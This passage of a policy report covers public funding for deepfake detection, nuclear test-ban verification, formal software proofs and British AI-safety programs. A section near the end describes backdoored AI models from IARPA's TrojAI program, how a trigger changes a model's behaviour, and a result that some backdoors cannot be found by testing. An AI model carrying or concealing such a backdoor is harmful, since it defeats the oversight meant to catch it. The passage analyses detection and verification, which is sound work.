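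Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) followed in 2020. Besides detecting fakes, its researchers tried to work out who had made them and whether the purpose was malicious. According to *DARPA Names Research Teams to Develop Manipulated Media Detection Tools* (Edwards, 2021), Kitware, SRI International, Purdue University and the University of California, Berkeley, led the research teams, and Lockheed Martin oversaw the prototype.

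The Congressional Research Service's briefing gives most of the yearly budgets in its 2020, 2021 and 2023 editions:

| US fiscal year | MediFor | SemaFor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $17.5 million | Not yet started |
| 2020 | $5.3 million | $9.7 million |
| 2021 | Final year, amount not given | $19.7 million |
| 2022 | Ended | $23.4 million requested |
| 2023 | Ended | About $22 million |
| 2024 | Ended | $18 million requested |

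These budgets add up to about $116 million if Congress granted both requests in full, not counting MediFor's first years. That is a lot of money for an academic field, but only slightly more than the $100 million that the cyber warfare start-up Twenty raised in a single round.

### The search for users

DARPA expected military commands and intelligence agencies to take over MediFor's tools. About a year into SemaFor, DARPA program manager Matt Turek told GovCIO Media that the agency was working with partners in the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, federal law enforcement and the health department.

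In March 2024, during SemaFor's final phase, DARPA announced two ways to share the work with the public. The first was an open catalog of tools. DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) credits the two programs with "hundreds of analytics and methods", but the catalog started with 19 components, according to Notebookcheck. Anyone can download them, including forgers who want to learn how to evade them. The second was AI FORCE (AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluations), a series of public contests. DARPA set a new task every four weeks, such as detecting synthetic speech, the subject of its *Challenge 4*.

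SemaFor ended in September 2024. In March 2025, DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) announced that the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, would take over AI FORCE and award research grants. In May 2025, Aptima (2025), which had led SemaFor's testing, announced a DARPA contract to look for ways to commercialize the research. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* reports that Aptima will identify markets and build prototypes, and that the tools had been tested in controlled settings such as simulated information warfare.

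All this is weak evidence of adoption. DARPA said in 2025 that it was moving SemaFor's tools into the US government, but it named no agency that used them. Intelligence agencies may well use them in secret. Newsrooms and social media companies have less reason for secrecy. If many of them had adopted the tools, DARPA probably would not have needed to pay Aptima to look for a market eight months after the program ended.

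### What the contests found

A private company, Facebook, ran the largest early contest. It offered $1 million in prizes and gave teams more than 100,000 videos of paid actors, some altered, to train their detectors. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that 2,114 people took part. The best model on the public test was right 82.56% of the time. The organizers then tested the entries on 10,000 videos that no entrant had seen, some of them from the internet, and the best score fell to 65.18%. The model with that score had ranked fourth on the public test, and the second-place model had ranked 37th.

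In-Q-Tel's research lab also entered and did worse on the unseen videos. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias note in *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II* that only about 60% of entries beat random guessing on those videos. None of the top entries used traditional forensic clues such as sensor noise, the kind of evidence MediFor's researchers had spent years studying. Meta AI thought that either such clues did not help with this task or few entrants were using them.

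Governments have run contests too. AI Singapore, a national research program, held the Trusted Media Challenge in 2021 and 2022 for tools that detect fakes in video and sound. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, paid up to twelve teams as much as €725,000 each over 13 months, so its contest worked more like a short research program than a prize. A team led by the film director Christoph Behl won in November 2025. SPRIND says in *Deepfake Detection and Prevention* that the team had the highest recognition rates for both AI-generated and genuine images, but it gives no figures, so outsiders cannot compare the winner with other detectors.

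The most informative results come from a contest that DSRI sponsored in 2025, described in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026). Teams submitted detection software without seeing any of the test videos, which came from 13 generators and 21 kinds of real footage. The organizers ran the software on computers without internet access and measured its AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real clip. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

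The University of Naples team won with 93%, against 74% for an older detector the organizers included for comparison. A South Korean team scored 88% after training on fakes from only one generator, which is some of the best evidence that a detector can learn something many fakes share. But the top five teams averaged 98% on videos from Runway's Gen-4 Turbo and only 77% on those from a newer generator, Seedance 1 Pro.

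The winner's AUC fell to 82% after the organizers processed the videos in ways that are common online. Compressing a video again in H.264, a very common format, reduced the top five teams' average from 88% to 77%. Filming the video as it played on a screen reduced the average to 62%. A forger needs no technical skill to film a screen, and ordinary users weaken the traces of forgery by accident whenever they share a clip.

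DSRI has extended the series to other media. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contest for synthetic speech, including recordings processed to disguise their origin. In March 2026 a team from Milan won a contest to find the altered parts of edited images, according to Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge* (2026).

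### How accurate detectors are now

SemaFor's own tools did badly in a test on fakes that had spread in real political life. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, collected 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, mostly in the United States, and whose status journalists or fact-checkers had established. The researchers, who work at Purdue, one of the universities that led a SemaFor team, tested four kinds of tools:

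| Kind of tool | Best AUC on images | Best AUC on video |
|---|---|---|
| Three tools from SemaFor | 57.2% | 66.0% |
| Twelve academic detectors | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| Commercial detectors (nine for images, three for video) | 96.2% | 78.0% |
| Four paid general-purpose AI models | 96.6% | 85.3% |

The three SemaFor tools were CNNDetection, KitwareDetector and GANattribution. On images, CNNDetection and GANattribution scored below 50%, meaning they tended to rate real images as more suspicious than fake ones. Lin and colleagues consider the comparison a little harsh, because researchers had built the tools for particular kinds of fakes and may have stopped updating them when the program ended. Three tools are also a small sample of what SemaFor produced.

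OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best results in the table, but they may overstate how well it detects new fakes. Paid models of this kind can search the web, and fact-checkers had already written about these images. A model would have no fact-checks to find in the first hours after a fake appears, when a warning would be most useful. GPT-5 also classified 18% of the fake images and 37% of the fake videos as genuine.

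The commercial detectors varied widely in accuracy. Several of their makers claim accuracy above 98% or 99%, yet four of the nine image detectors were right less than 65% of the time. About 86% of the images were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have been more accurate than five of the nine. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), which compared 36 models on 100 difficult images, also found that commercial tools generally did better than free ones. Newsrooms can't easily tell the good products from the bad, which is the same problem Akerlof described for buyers of used cars.

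Free detectors have done no better in more recent tests. Ren and colleagues, some of whom work for the company scam.ai, ran 23 versions of free detectors on images from 291 generators in February 2026. The best averaged 75% accuracy. Average accuracy on images from three leading commercial generators, Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7, was 18–30%. On recent AI video, the best detector in *FakeI2V-Bench* reached an AUC of about 80%.

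*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, September 2026) tested nine detectors on five-second silent videos of one person speaking, as in an interview or official statement. The best detector had an AUC of 69.7%, compared with 89.9% on an earlier set of fakes, mostly face swaps and animated faces.

Human viewers called 52.6% of the fakes in DF26 fake, compared with 24.0% of the real videos, which is clearly better than chance. They did no better than chance on videos that one generator, LTX 2.3, made from a still image, calling 25.2% of them fake. That generator's videos were relatively easy for detectors to identify, with AUCs of up to 83.8%, so the detectors must have used traces that people cannot see.

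People and software may therefore detect fakes better together. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) reports that 200 people outperformed 95 detectors on two other sets of videos, and that combining human and machine judgments improved detection. Using both could help a newsroom check one doubtful video, but it would be too slow for a social network that receives millions.

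False alarms are the main obstacle to automatic checking on that scale. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve detectors on modern AI images and about 9,000 genuine smartphone photos. None had an AUC above 62.4%. When allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the real images, none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes. If a website received a million images, 10,000 of them fake, a detector with that performance would catch 1,350 fakes and wrongly flag 49,500 genuine images, so fewer than 3% of the images it flagged would be fake.

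A detector can look much safer than it is if its makers choose the wrong cutoff, the score above which it labels an image fake. When von Stryk and Keuper set one detector's cutoff using older fakes, it flagged 0.2% of the genuine phone photos, but when they used modern fakes in the same way, it flagged 39.1%. Almost all the photos came from phones released before 2021. False alarms might be even more common with newer phones, which use more AI to process each picture. A politician who wanted to dismiss a genuine photo could run it through several detectors and publish only the result that labeled it fake.

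### Did the programs fail?

There is a fairly simple case that DARPA's programs failed. After about eight years and more than $100 million, three of the tools performed poorly on real political fakes, and no major user is publicly known. The best detectors now come from private companies. Even the academic contests depend partly on private research, since the winner of DSRI's video contest and several other leading teams built on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model from Meta.

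Some of the field's apparent progress may also not be real. Pagon (2026) warns of a feedback loop in which researchers build ever more complex detectors to do well on tests that do not resemble real deepfakes. Pagon's audit checks whether a very simple classifier, added to a general-purpose model, can nearly match a specialized detector on a given test. If it can, the test mostly measures a general understanding of images or sound.

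Defenders of MediFor and SemaFor can argue that the programs' main product was a group of experts and a habit of independent testing, and that no one should expect a detector from 2020 to recognize fakes from 2025. The research company STR won a SemaFor contract in August 2020, according to SAM Daily's *HR001120C0129 Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2024). STR and Aptima later helped run DSRI's contests, which are better designed than Facebook's because they keep all the test material secret. Detectors in those contests have made real progress against unfamiliar generators.

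This argument has some merit, but nobody has shown how much weaker the field would be without DARPA. Facebook attracted more than 2,000 entrants with its own money, and banks have a commercial reason to pay for protection against impersonation. The programs probably made the most difference to independent testing, because companies that sell detectors have little reason to pay for tests that might embarrass them. But premise 4 does not hold for the detectors themselves, because there is little public evidence that people use them, and the ones researchers have tested have fallen behind the generators.

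Ongoing funding might have helped, because a detector needs regular updates, like antivirus software, and DARPA programs end after a few years. Updating a detector can be cheap. All nine detectors in DF26 were trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated faces from 2019. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best of them on official-statement videos from a single free generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC rose from 66.5% to 96.8% on videos from Grok Imagine and from 76.6% to 95.6% on videos from Google's Veo 3.1, although its training included neither generator. DF26 has 71 official-statement videos from HunyuanVideo 1.5, and each takes about 12 minutes to generate on one high-end chip. Generating them all would cost about $43, assuming the chip costs $3 an hour.

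Retraining does not always work so well. The same detector got slightly worse on videos from Kling 3.0, and training it on LTX 2.3 instead lowered its average AUC from 76.0% to 72.3%. Developers therefore have to try training on several generators, test each result, and repeat this whenever an important new generator appears. Legal restrictions also limit retraining, because the platform that supplied DF26's commercial videos forbids anyone to train on them. A government could pay a small permanent team to update free detectors and publish their error rates, and negotiate with AI companies for the right to train on their output.

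### Provenance records and watermarks

The alternative is to mark media at creation, so that viewers do not have to look for traces of faking afterwards. Meta AI suggested this after its own contest, and the Congressional Research Service's briefing mentions it as a way out of the "cat-and-mouse game" between generators and detectors.

A provenance record is a signed history of a file. A camera can sign an entry that states when it took a photo, and editing software can add a signed entry for each change. If anyone later secretly alters the picture or the record, the signatures no longer match. The record needs signatures because anyone can alter an unsigned one. When von Stryk and Keuper collected about a million images whose files listed a smartphone as the camera, their filters removed almost 10% as probable screenshots, drawings, logos and other non-photographs.

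Unlike a provenance record, which can show that a photo is genuine, a watermark can show that media is fake. The company that runs a generator hides a pattern too faint for people to notice in everything the generator produces, and the company's software can later check for that pattern.

Companies, rather than governments, have paid for most of this work. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021 to write the leading standard for provenance records, and Google developed SynthID, a widely used watermark. A 2020 US law did direct the National Science Foundation to support research on the authenticity of information and the standards agency NIST to support work on measurements and standards. SPRIND's contest also invited tools for authenticating images, but a detector won.

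Both methods have serious limits. Social media sites often discard the record when they compress a file. Someone who films a screen with a signing camera gets a valid signature on a fake scene. A genuine photo with a false caption also passes the check, and Lin and colleagues worry that labels could make people trust misleading content because it carries no warning. A record of time and place could also endanger someone who films police abuse, so photographers need to be able to leave those details out. Watermarks work only if whoever runs the generator cooperates, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can usually switch the watermark off.

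The value of a provenance record also depends heavily on what share of genuine images have one. Suppose 1 image in 100 is fake, no fake has a valid signature and 30% of genuine images do. An unsigned image then has a 1.4% chance of being fake, hardly more than the 1% for all images. If 99% of genuine images had signatures, the chance would be about 50%, and viewers would have good reason to suspect an unsigned image.

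Public money could therefore do more good by spreading the use of existing provenance records than by inventing new kinds. A government could require cameras that sign their images when it buys equipment, or pay for small newsrooms to adopt the standard. It could also sign its own announcements, which would be useful long before most private photos carry a signature. If Ukraine's government had signed all its official videos in 2022, the missing signature on the fake surrender video would have been a warning to anyone who checked.

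## Verification technology for test bans, software and AI systems

A detector of fake videos needs retraining whenever an important new generator appears. A seismometer that records underground nuclear explosions remains effective much longer, because nobody can redesign a bomb to stop it shaking the ground. Verification technology may therefore suit public programs better than shields do. The funder can often set a fixed standard of success, such as detecting every explosion above a certain size, and the result can stay useful long after the program ends.

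People can still try to get around verification checks, and some checks are as fragile as deepfake detectors. But one of DARPA's oldest successes was in verification, and it is a better guide to AI treaties than most of the programs discussed so far.

### Project Vela

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a nuclear test ban on October 31, 1958. American policy was to sign only if an effective control system could police the ban, according to *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a paper from the time. According to Defense Media Network, President Eisenhower wanted a ban partly because a 1954 test had exposed Marshall Islanders to high levels of radiation and brought the United States bad publicity.

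On September 2, 1959, after a panel of scientists had reviewed the problem, the Defense Department started a research program called Project Vela and gave the money to ARPA, which later became DARPA. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) lists detecting smaller explosions among the program's goals.

One part of the project, Vela Hotel, built satellites to watch for tests in space. Each carried 12 external X-ray detectors and 18 internal detectors for neutrons and gamma rays, according to *Vela*, a history of the satellites. A panel had considered explosions up to 300 million kilometers away, about twice the distance to the Sun, according to a 1960 Air Force document in an archive run by ICAAD. Later satellites also looked for the double flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, which occurs because the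 shock wave briefly hides the fireball.

Another part, Vela Uniform, studied the seismic waves from underground tests. Detecting a tremor was easier than showing whether an explosion or an earthquake had caused it. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake occurs when rock slips along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. To compare these mixtures, seismologists needed matching instruments in many countries. DARPA's *Vela* describes the agency's role in developing a worldwide network of standard seismographs, whose records also helped geologists establish the theory of plate tectonics.

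Even a well-designed verification system can produce ambiguous results. In September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. A White House panel thought the flash was probably not from a nuclear test, but many intelligence analysts thought it was, and the public evidence has never settled the question.

### Why the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests

Tests in the atmosphere scatter radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometers away, which is how the United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. A well-sealed underground test releases almost no debris, and a small one looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. American negotiators therefore wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders regarded the inspections as spying. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections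 a year and the Soviet Union was offering three.

They never closed this gap. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders, as Grey Dynamics' *Project Vela and “the Incident”* explains.

Better instruments can partly make up for fewer inspections. Suppose a country has 100 tremors a year that might be small explosions, and one of them is a secret test. Seven random inspections would have a 7% chance of finding it. If better seismology ruled out 80 of the tremors, seven inspections would have a 35% chance, and even three would have a 15% chance. Progress in seismology helped the United States reduce its demand, which had once been 20 inspections a year.

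A country could also try to hide a nuclear test by setting it off in an underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. In a 1966 experiment in Mississippi, American scientists set off a small nuclear explosion inside a cavity left by an earlier one, and the signal was only about one-seventieth as strong as it would have been in solid rock. However, a large explosion needs an enormous cavity, which is hard to dig in secret. Cavities therefore raise the size of the smallest test that instruments can reliably detect, but the instruments can still detect larger tests.

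### Whether technology or politics made the treaties possible

Vela's satellites cannot have been essential to the 1963 treaty, because the three governments signed it on August 5 and the first satellites went up in mid-October, a week after the treaty took effect. DARPA wrongly dates the first launch to three days after the signing. Public fear of fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis better explain the agreement. The prospect of satellites may still have reassured American senators, who had to approve the treaty.

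Verification mattered more for the next limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, so each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions. Seismologists used a relationship of roughly this form:

*m* = *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(*Y*)

where *m* is the magnitude of the tremor, *Y* is the explosive yield in kilotons and *a* depends on the rock. The rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada. If that added 0.35 to the magnitude, an analyst who used the Nevada value of *a* would overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440.

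American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, while many seismologists correctly argued that the officials' formula was wrong. Measurements at the test sites had to wait until relations between the two countries improved. In 1988 each country let the other measure one of its explosions from close by, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

Good verification technology is not enough to bring a treaty into force. Countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Opponents argued, among other things, that small tests could escape detection. The treaty's monitoring network has since detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, which was smaller than one kiloton, but the treaty has still not come into force.

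The technology affected which bans governments could trust, but it did not make them want a ban. Vela did better by the standard of premise 4 than most of the programs in this report, because governments used its results for decades and seismographs don't help anyone build a bomb.

### Proving that software is correct

Computer scientists can check programs to an even firmer standard with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification. The specification states precisely what the program must or must not do. An engineer might specify, for example, that no input can make the program write outside its own area of memory. The engineer also needs a mathematical model of the program and the machine it runs on. A person or an AI system then writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step.

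Tests cannot provide the same assurance, because a program has too many possible inputs to try them all. There are 256¹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, possible inputs of ten bytes. A computer that tried a million of them every second would need about 38 billion years. A proof can cover them all at once because it relies only on properties they share.

For a long time formal verification was far too slow for ordinary software. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices. Researchers at a government-funded Australian laboratory completed the main proof for its roughly 8,700 lines of code in 2009. It took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. The real figure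 would probably be higher, since the effort has tended to grow faster than the program. Even seL4 has gaps, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that the version for several processor cores remains unverified.

DARPA tested whether such proofs would stop real attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which began in 2012, rebuilt the software of a small drone and a full-size helicopter with verified components, including the seL4 kernel. The agency then gave professional hackers six weeks and much more access to the helicopter's computers than an enemy would have. The hackers could not take control of the helicopter. The kernel kept each part of the system separate, so hackers who controlled the camera could not reach the flight controls.

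Six weeks is short compared with the years a foreign intelligence service might spend. But few security programs have tested their results against determined attackers at all, and DARPA's MediFor and SemaFor programs for detecting fakes have no comparable public result.

### The proofs of October 2026

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem in which Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs use. The researchers could turn existing fuzzing tests into specifications because each test already defined what counted as a failure. Claude then proved that each test program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller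 than 64 megabytes.

The proofs cover 239 such test programs and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They run to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), 900 times as many as the original seL4 proof. Nobody has to read them, because the proof checker checks them automatically. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models, since the checker rejects any step a model makes up.

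Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files.

The comparison with seL4 makes the newer proofs look better than they are, because they establish much less about each program. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, whereas the newer proofs mostly show that a program does not crash. An image library that turned every photo into a black square could therefore pass. Anthropic went further in at least one case, using Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard.

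The proofs also apply only to a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor and a fixed amount of memory, running a program that does one thing at a time. RISC-V processors are much less common in offices and hospitals than those with Intel's x86 design. A hospital with x86 machines would benefit from the bug fixes, but the proofs do not cover the code its machines run. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for an x86 program and calls x86 notably harder to model.

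Even a perfect proof covers only what is in the specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but notes that verified systems can still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. Their company sells help with this, but the point is sound. For example, a proof that a hospital's login program never crashes does not stop a criminal from logging in with a nurse's stolen password.

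Proofs that rule out only one kind of software flaw can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success but still leave it high. In the earlier example, an attacker had ten flaws to try, and fixing each with 80% probability left an 89% chance that at least one still worked. Microsoft and Google have both estimated that about 70% of the serious flaws in some of their main products are memory errors. If seven of the ten flaws were memory errors and proofs eliminated all of them, the attacker would have three left to try. With each of those still fixed with 80% probability, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

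Galois, which worked on HACMS and sells formal verification, goes further in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* and suggests that proofs could end the race to patch each new flaw. Organizations would first have to install the verified software, which many hospitals would be slow to do. A proof also covers only one version of a program, so developers would have to repeat the work after every change, though AI makes this much more affordable.

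### What governments paid for and what AI companies paid for

The Anthropic project depended on decades of public research. Its proof checker, Rocq, began in the 1980s at Inria, France's national computer science institute. The Australian government paid for much of seL4, and DARPA paid to show that verified software could resist attack. No company had much reason to fund this work at the time, because almost nobody could afford to use the results.

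Private money made the method work on a large scale. Google runs the fuzzing service that supplied the specifications, and Anthropic trained Claude mainly to sell it for other work. Without the public research, AI companies would probably have had to build their own proof checkers, and they could have done so, but later. Formal verification would still be limited to helicopters and a few other expensive systems if the companies hadn't built their models. Public money seems to have made the most difference early, when the work was slow and had no market.

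A British public agency has reached a similar conclusion about its own spending.

### Britain's programs for checking AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's rough equivalent of DARPA, started its Safeguarded AI program in 2024 with a plan for controlling powerful AI. An AI system would propose an action, such as changing the flow of power through an electricity grid, and a "gatekeeper" would allow it only with a mathematical guarantee that the risk was acceptably low. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

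The agency had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organization to develop the machine learning this required, but it canceled the competition in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who then directed the program, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would "come online soon by default". He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

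This is a rare case of a public funder testing its own spending for additionality and acting on the result. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools that AI systems can use to write and check proofs. It also dropped a planned funding round for uses such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan from May 2026, gives a second reason for the change: international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time. The tools may well succeed, but the original aim of changing how the world deploys AI depended on politics, as the test bans did.

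ARIA then invited teams to build verified security software. It offered them £2.5–3.5 million each, and £2–3 million to a separate team that would attack the results, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). Anthropic and Theorem published their proofs before ARIA announced the winners. Public money could still add something, because ARIA asks for finished components designed for a stated threat, tests them against attackers and helps get them into use. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now accepts further proposals throughout the year.

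A second program, Scaling Trust, concerns AI agents that act for different people. If one company's agent negotiates with another's, each side needs to check what the other agent has promised and whether it can keep that promise. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* combines research grants with a prize of several million pounds. Teams will compete for the prize in an "Arena" where some AI agents try to cooperate securely while others try to exploit them. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million. The contract to build and run the Arena is worth up to £10 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect.

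The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. Only some of this research produces ways to check a system, while the rest tries to make systems safer. The fund opened with £15 million, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*, and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also support the fund.

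| Program | Budget | Changes of course | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Canceled an £18 million award for machine learning and turned to cybersecurity | Ends in late 2027; no cybersecurity winners announced |
| Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | Delayed the Arena from the third quarter of 2026 to early 2027 | Open to new proposals |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million in the first round | Grew from £15 million, then put off a second round | More than 60 projects funded; closed to applicants |

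The Alignment Project has attracted private money, which an economist would count in its favor. But a fifth of its first round came from one company whose products the research may show to be unsafe. This conflict of interest matters less for basic research than it would for an inspection, and AISI could reduce it by keeping donors out of funding decisions. The government had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program that year as unlikely. Researchers who had planned around the second round face the same kind of unpredictability that discourages vaccine companies.

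None of the three programs has yet produced a check that regulators or AI developers are known to rely on. They are still young, and Vela took years to give seismologists a worldwide network.

### Hidden behavior in AI models

Engineers can prove properties of ordinary software because they can specify what it should do. Nobody can yet write such a specification for "this model will not deceive its user", so the most important checks on AI have to rely on evidence weaker than proof.

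IARPA, which also funded the tests for engineered organisms, started the TrojAI program in 2019 to detect backdoors in AI models, which someone can plant by tampering with a model's training. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a certain trigger appears. In IARPA's example, a self-driving car recognizes ordinary stop signs but mistakes one with a sticky note on it for a speed limit sign. Research teams in the program received collections of models, some with backdoors, and had to identify the unsafe ones. The standards agency NIST scored their answers.

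This standard is less fixed than it looks, and closer to a test of deepfake detectors than a test of seismometers, because the organizers planted the backdoors themselves and a real attacker could design one that the detectors had never encountered. Shafi Goldwasser and other cryptographers also proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find by testing the model's answers. An inspector would have to examine the model's internal workings or how the developer trained it, and even that might not be enough.

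### Checking how AI chips are used

Governments that wanted to limit dangerous AI development would need to know where the most powerful chips are and what they are being used for. They can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the key or moving the chip.

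Checking what a chip computes is much harder. The chip might keep a signed log of its work, as a camera can sign a photo, but the inspector would have to trust the hardware that writes the log. An owner who keeps the chip in a private building can spend months trying to tamper with it.

Neither of ARIA's programs is devoted to this problem, although Scaling Trust includes work on "new roots of trust anchored in the physical world", which could help. In the United States, the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. Such a rule makes chip makers, rather than public research funders, pay most of the cost. That could work for location checks, because the basic method is simple, but a chip maker has little reason to invent a log that a rival country's inspectors would trust. The case for public research is stronger for such logs,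 for the same reason that it was strong for seismology in 1959.

Most checks on AI need the consent of whoever owns the chips or the model, which limits the comparison with Vela. A seismometer in Norway can record a Russian explosion without Russia's permission. AISI has early access to leading models largely because companies agree to provide it. A government can require access from companies on its own territory, but it would need a treaty to get inspectors into another country's data centers. Satellites can photograph those buildings and measure the heat they give off, but cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

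## Whether public funds can keep pace with AI

Premise 5, that what held in earlier fields will hold for AI, could fail for two reasons. Companies spend far more on AI than governments spend on protection from it, and models improve a great deal during a typical public program. A security tool that relies on an AI model from 2024 may already be obsolete, whereas seismographs from the 1960s stayed useful for decades.

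### How much governments and companies spend

Public programs for defensive AI are tiny compared with the industry. The table gives yearly averages for programs that last several years.

| Program or company | Approximate spending per year |
|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, prizes only | $15 million |
| Safeguarded AI, run by Britain's research agency ARIA | $20 million |
| SemaFor, DARPA's program on faked media (2023) | $22 million |
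| In-Q-Tel, government money, mostly not for protection | $114 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company, capital spending (2026) | $175–185 billion |

Alphabet's figure is the forecast it gave investors in February 2026. Most of the money is for data centers and the machines inside them. Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in the same month.

Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Britain is putting £100 million into a new laboratory. Suppose Britain spent the full budgets of this laboratory, Safeguarded AI, Scaling Trust and the Alignment Project in one year, and the United States paid out all the AI Cyber Challenge prizes again. The total would be about $340 million, which Alphabet spends in about 17 hours.

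The gap is also growing. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year. Even if revenue only quadrupled each year, a public budget that stayed fixed for three years would shrink 64-fold relative to it.

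Total spending is a poor guide to influence, though, because a public funder only has to change a neglected part of the field. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put funding for technical research on AI misuse and misalignment at roughly $100 million a year. An extra $20 million would increase that by a fifth, but is only about 0.01% of Alphabet's capital spending.

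The AI industry's size still makes protection more expensive, because public programs compete with AI companies for staff. One IFP proposal would spend about 70% of a $100 million budget on expert staff over five years, or about $14 million a year. That would pay for 40 people at $350,000 each, and a leading AI company could easily offer them more.

### How far models move during one program

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would rise about 28 points during a two-year program and about 56 during a four-year one. By comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*.

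Funders can lose almost as much time before the work begins. American researchers wait up to 20 months for a grant, according to IFP, and the index would rise by about 23 points in that time.

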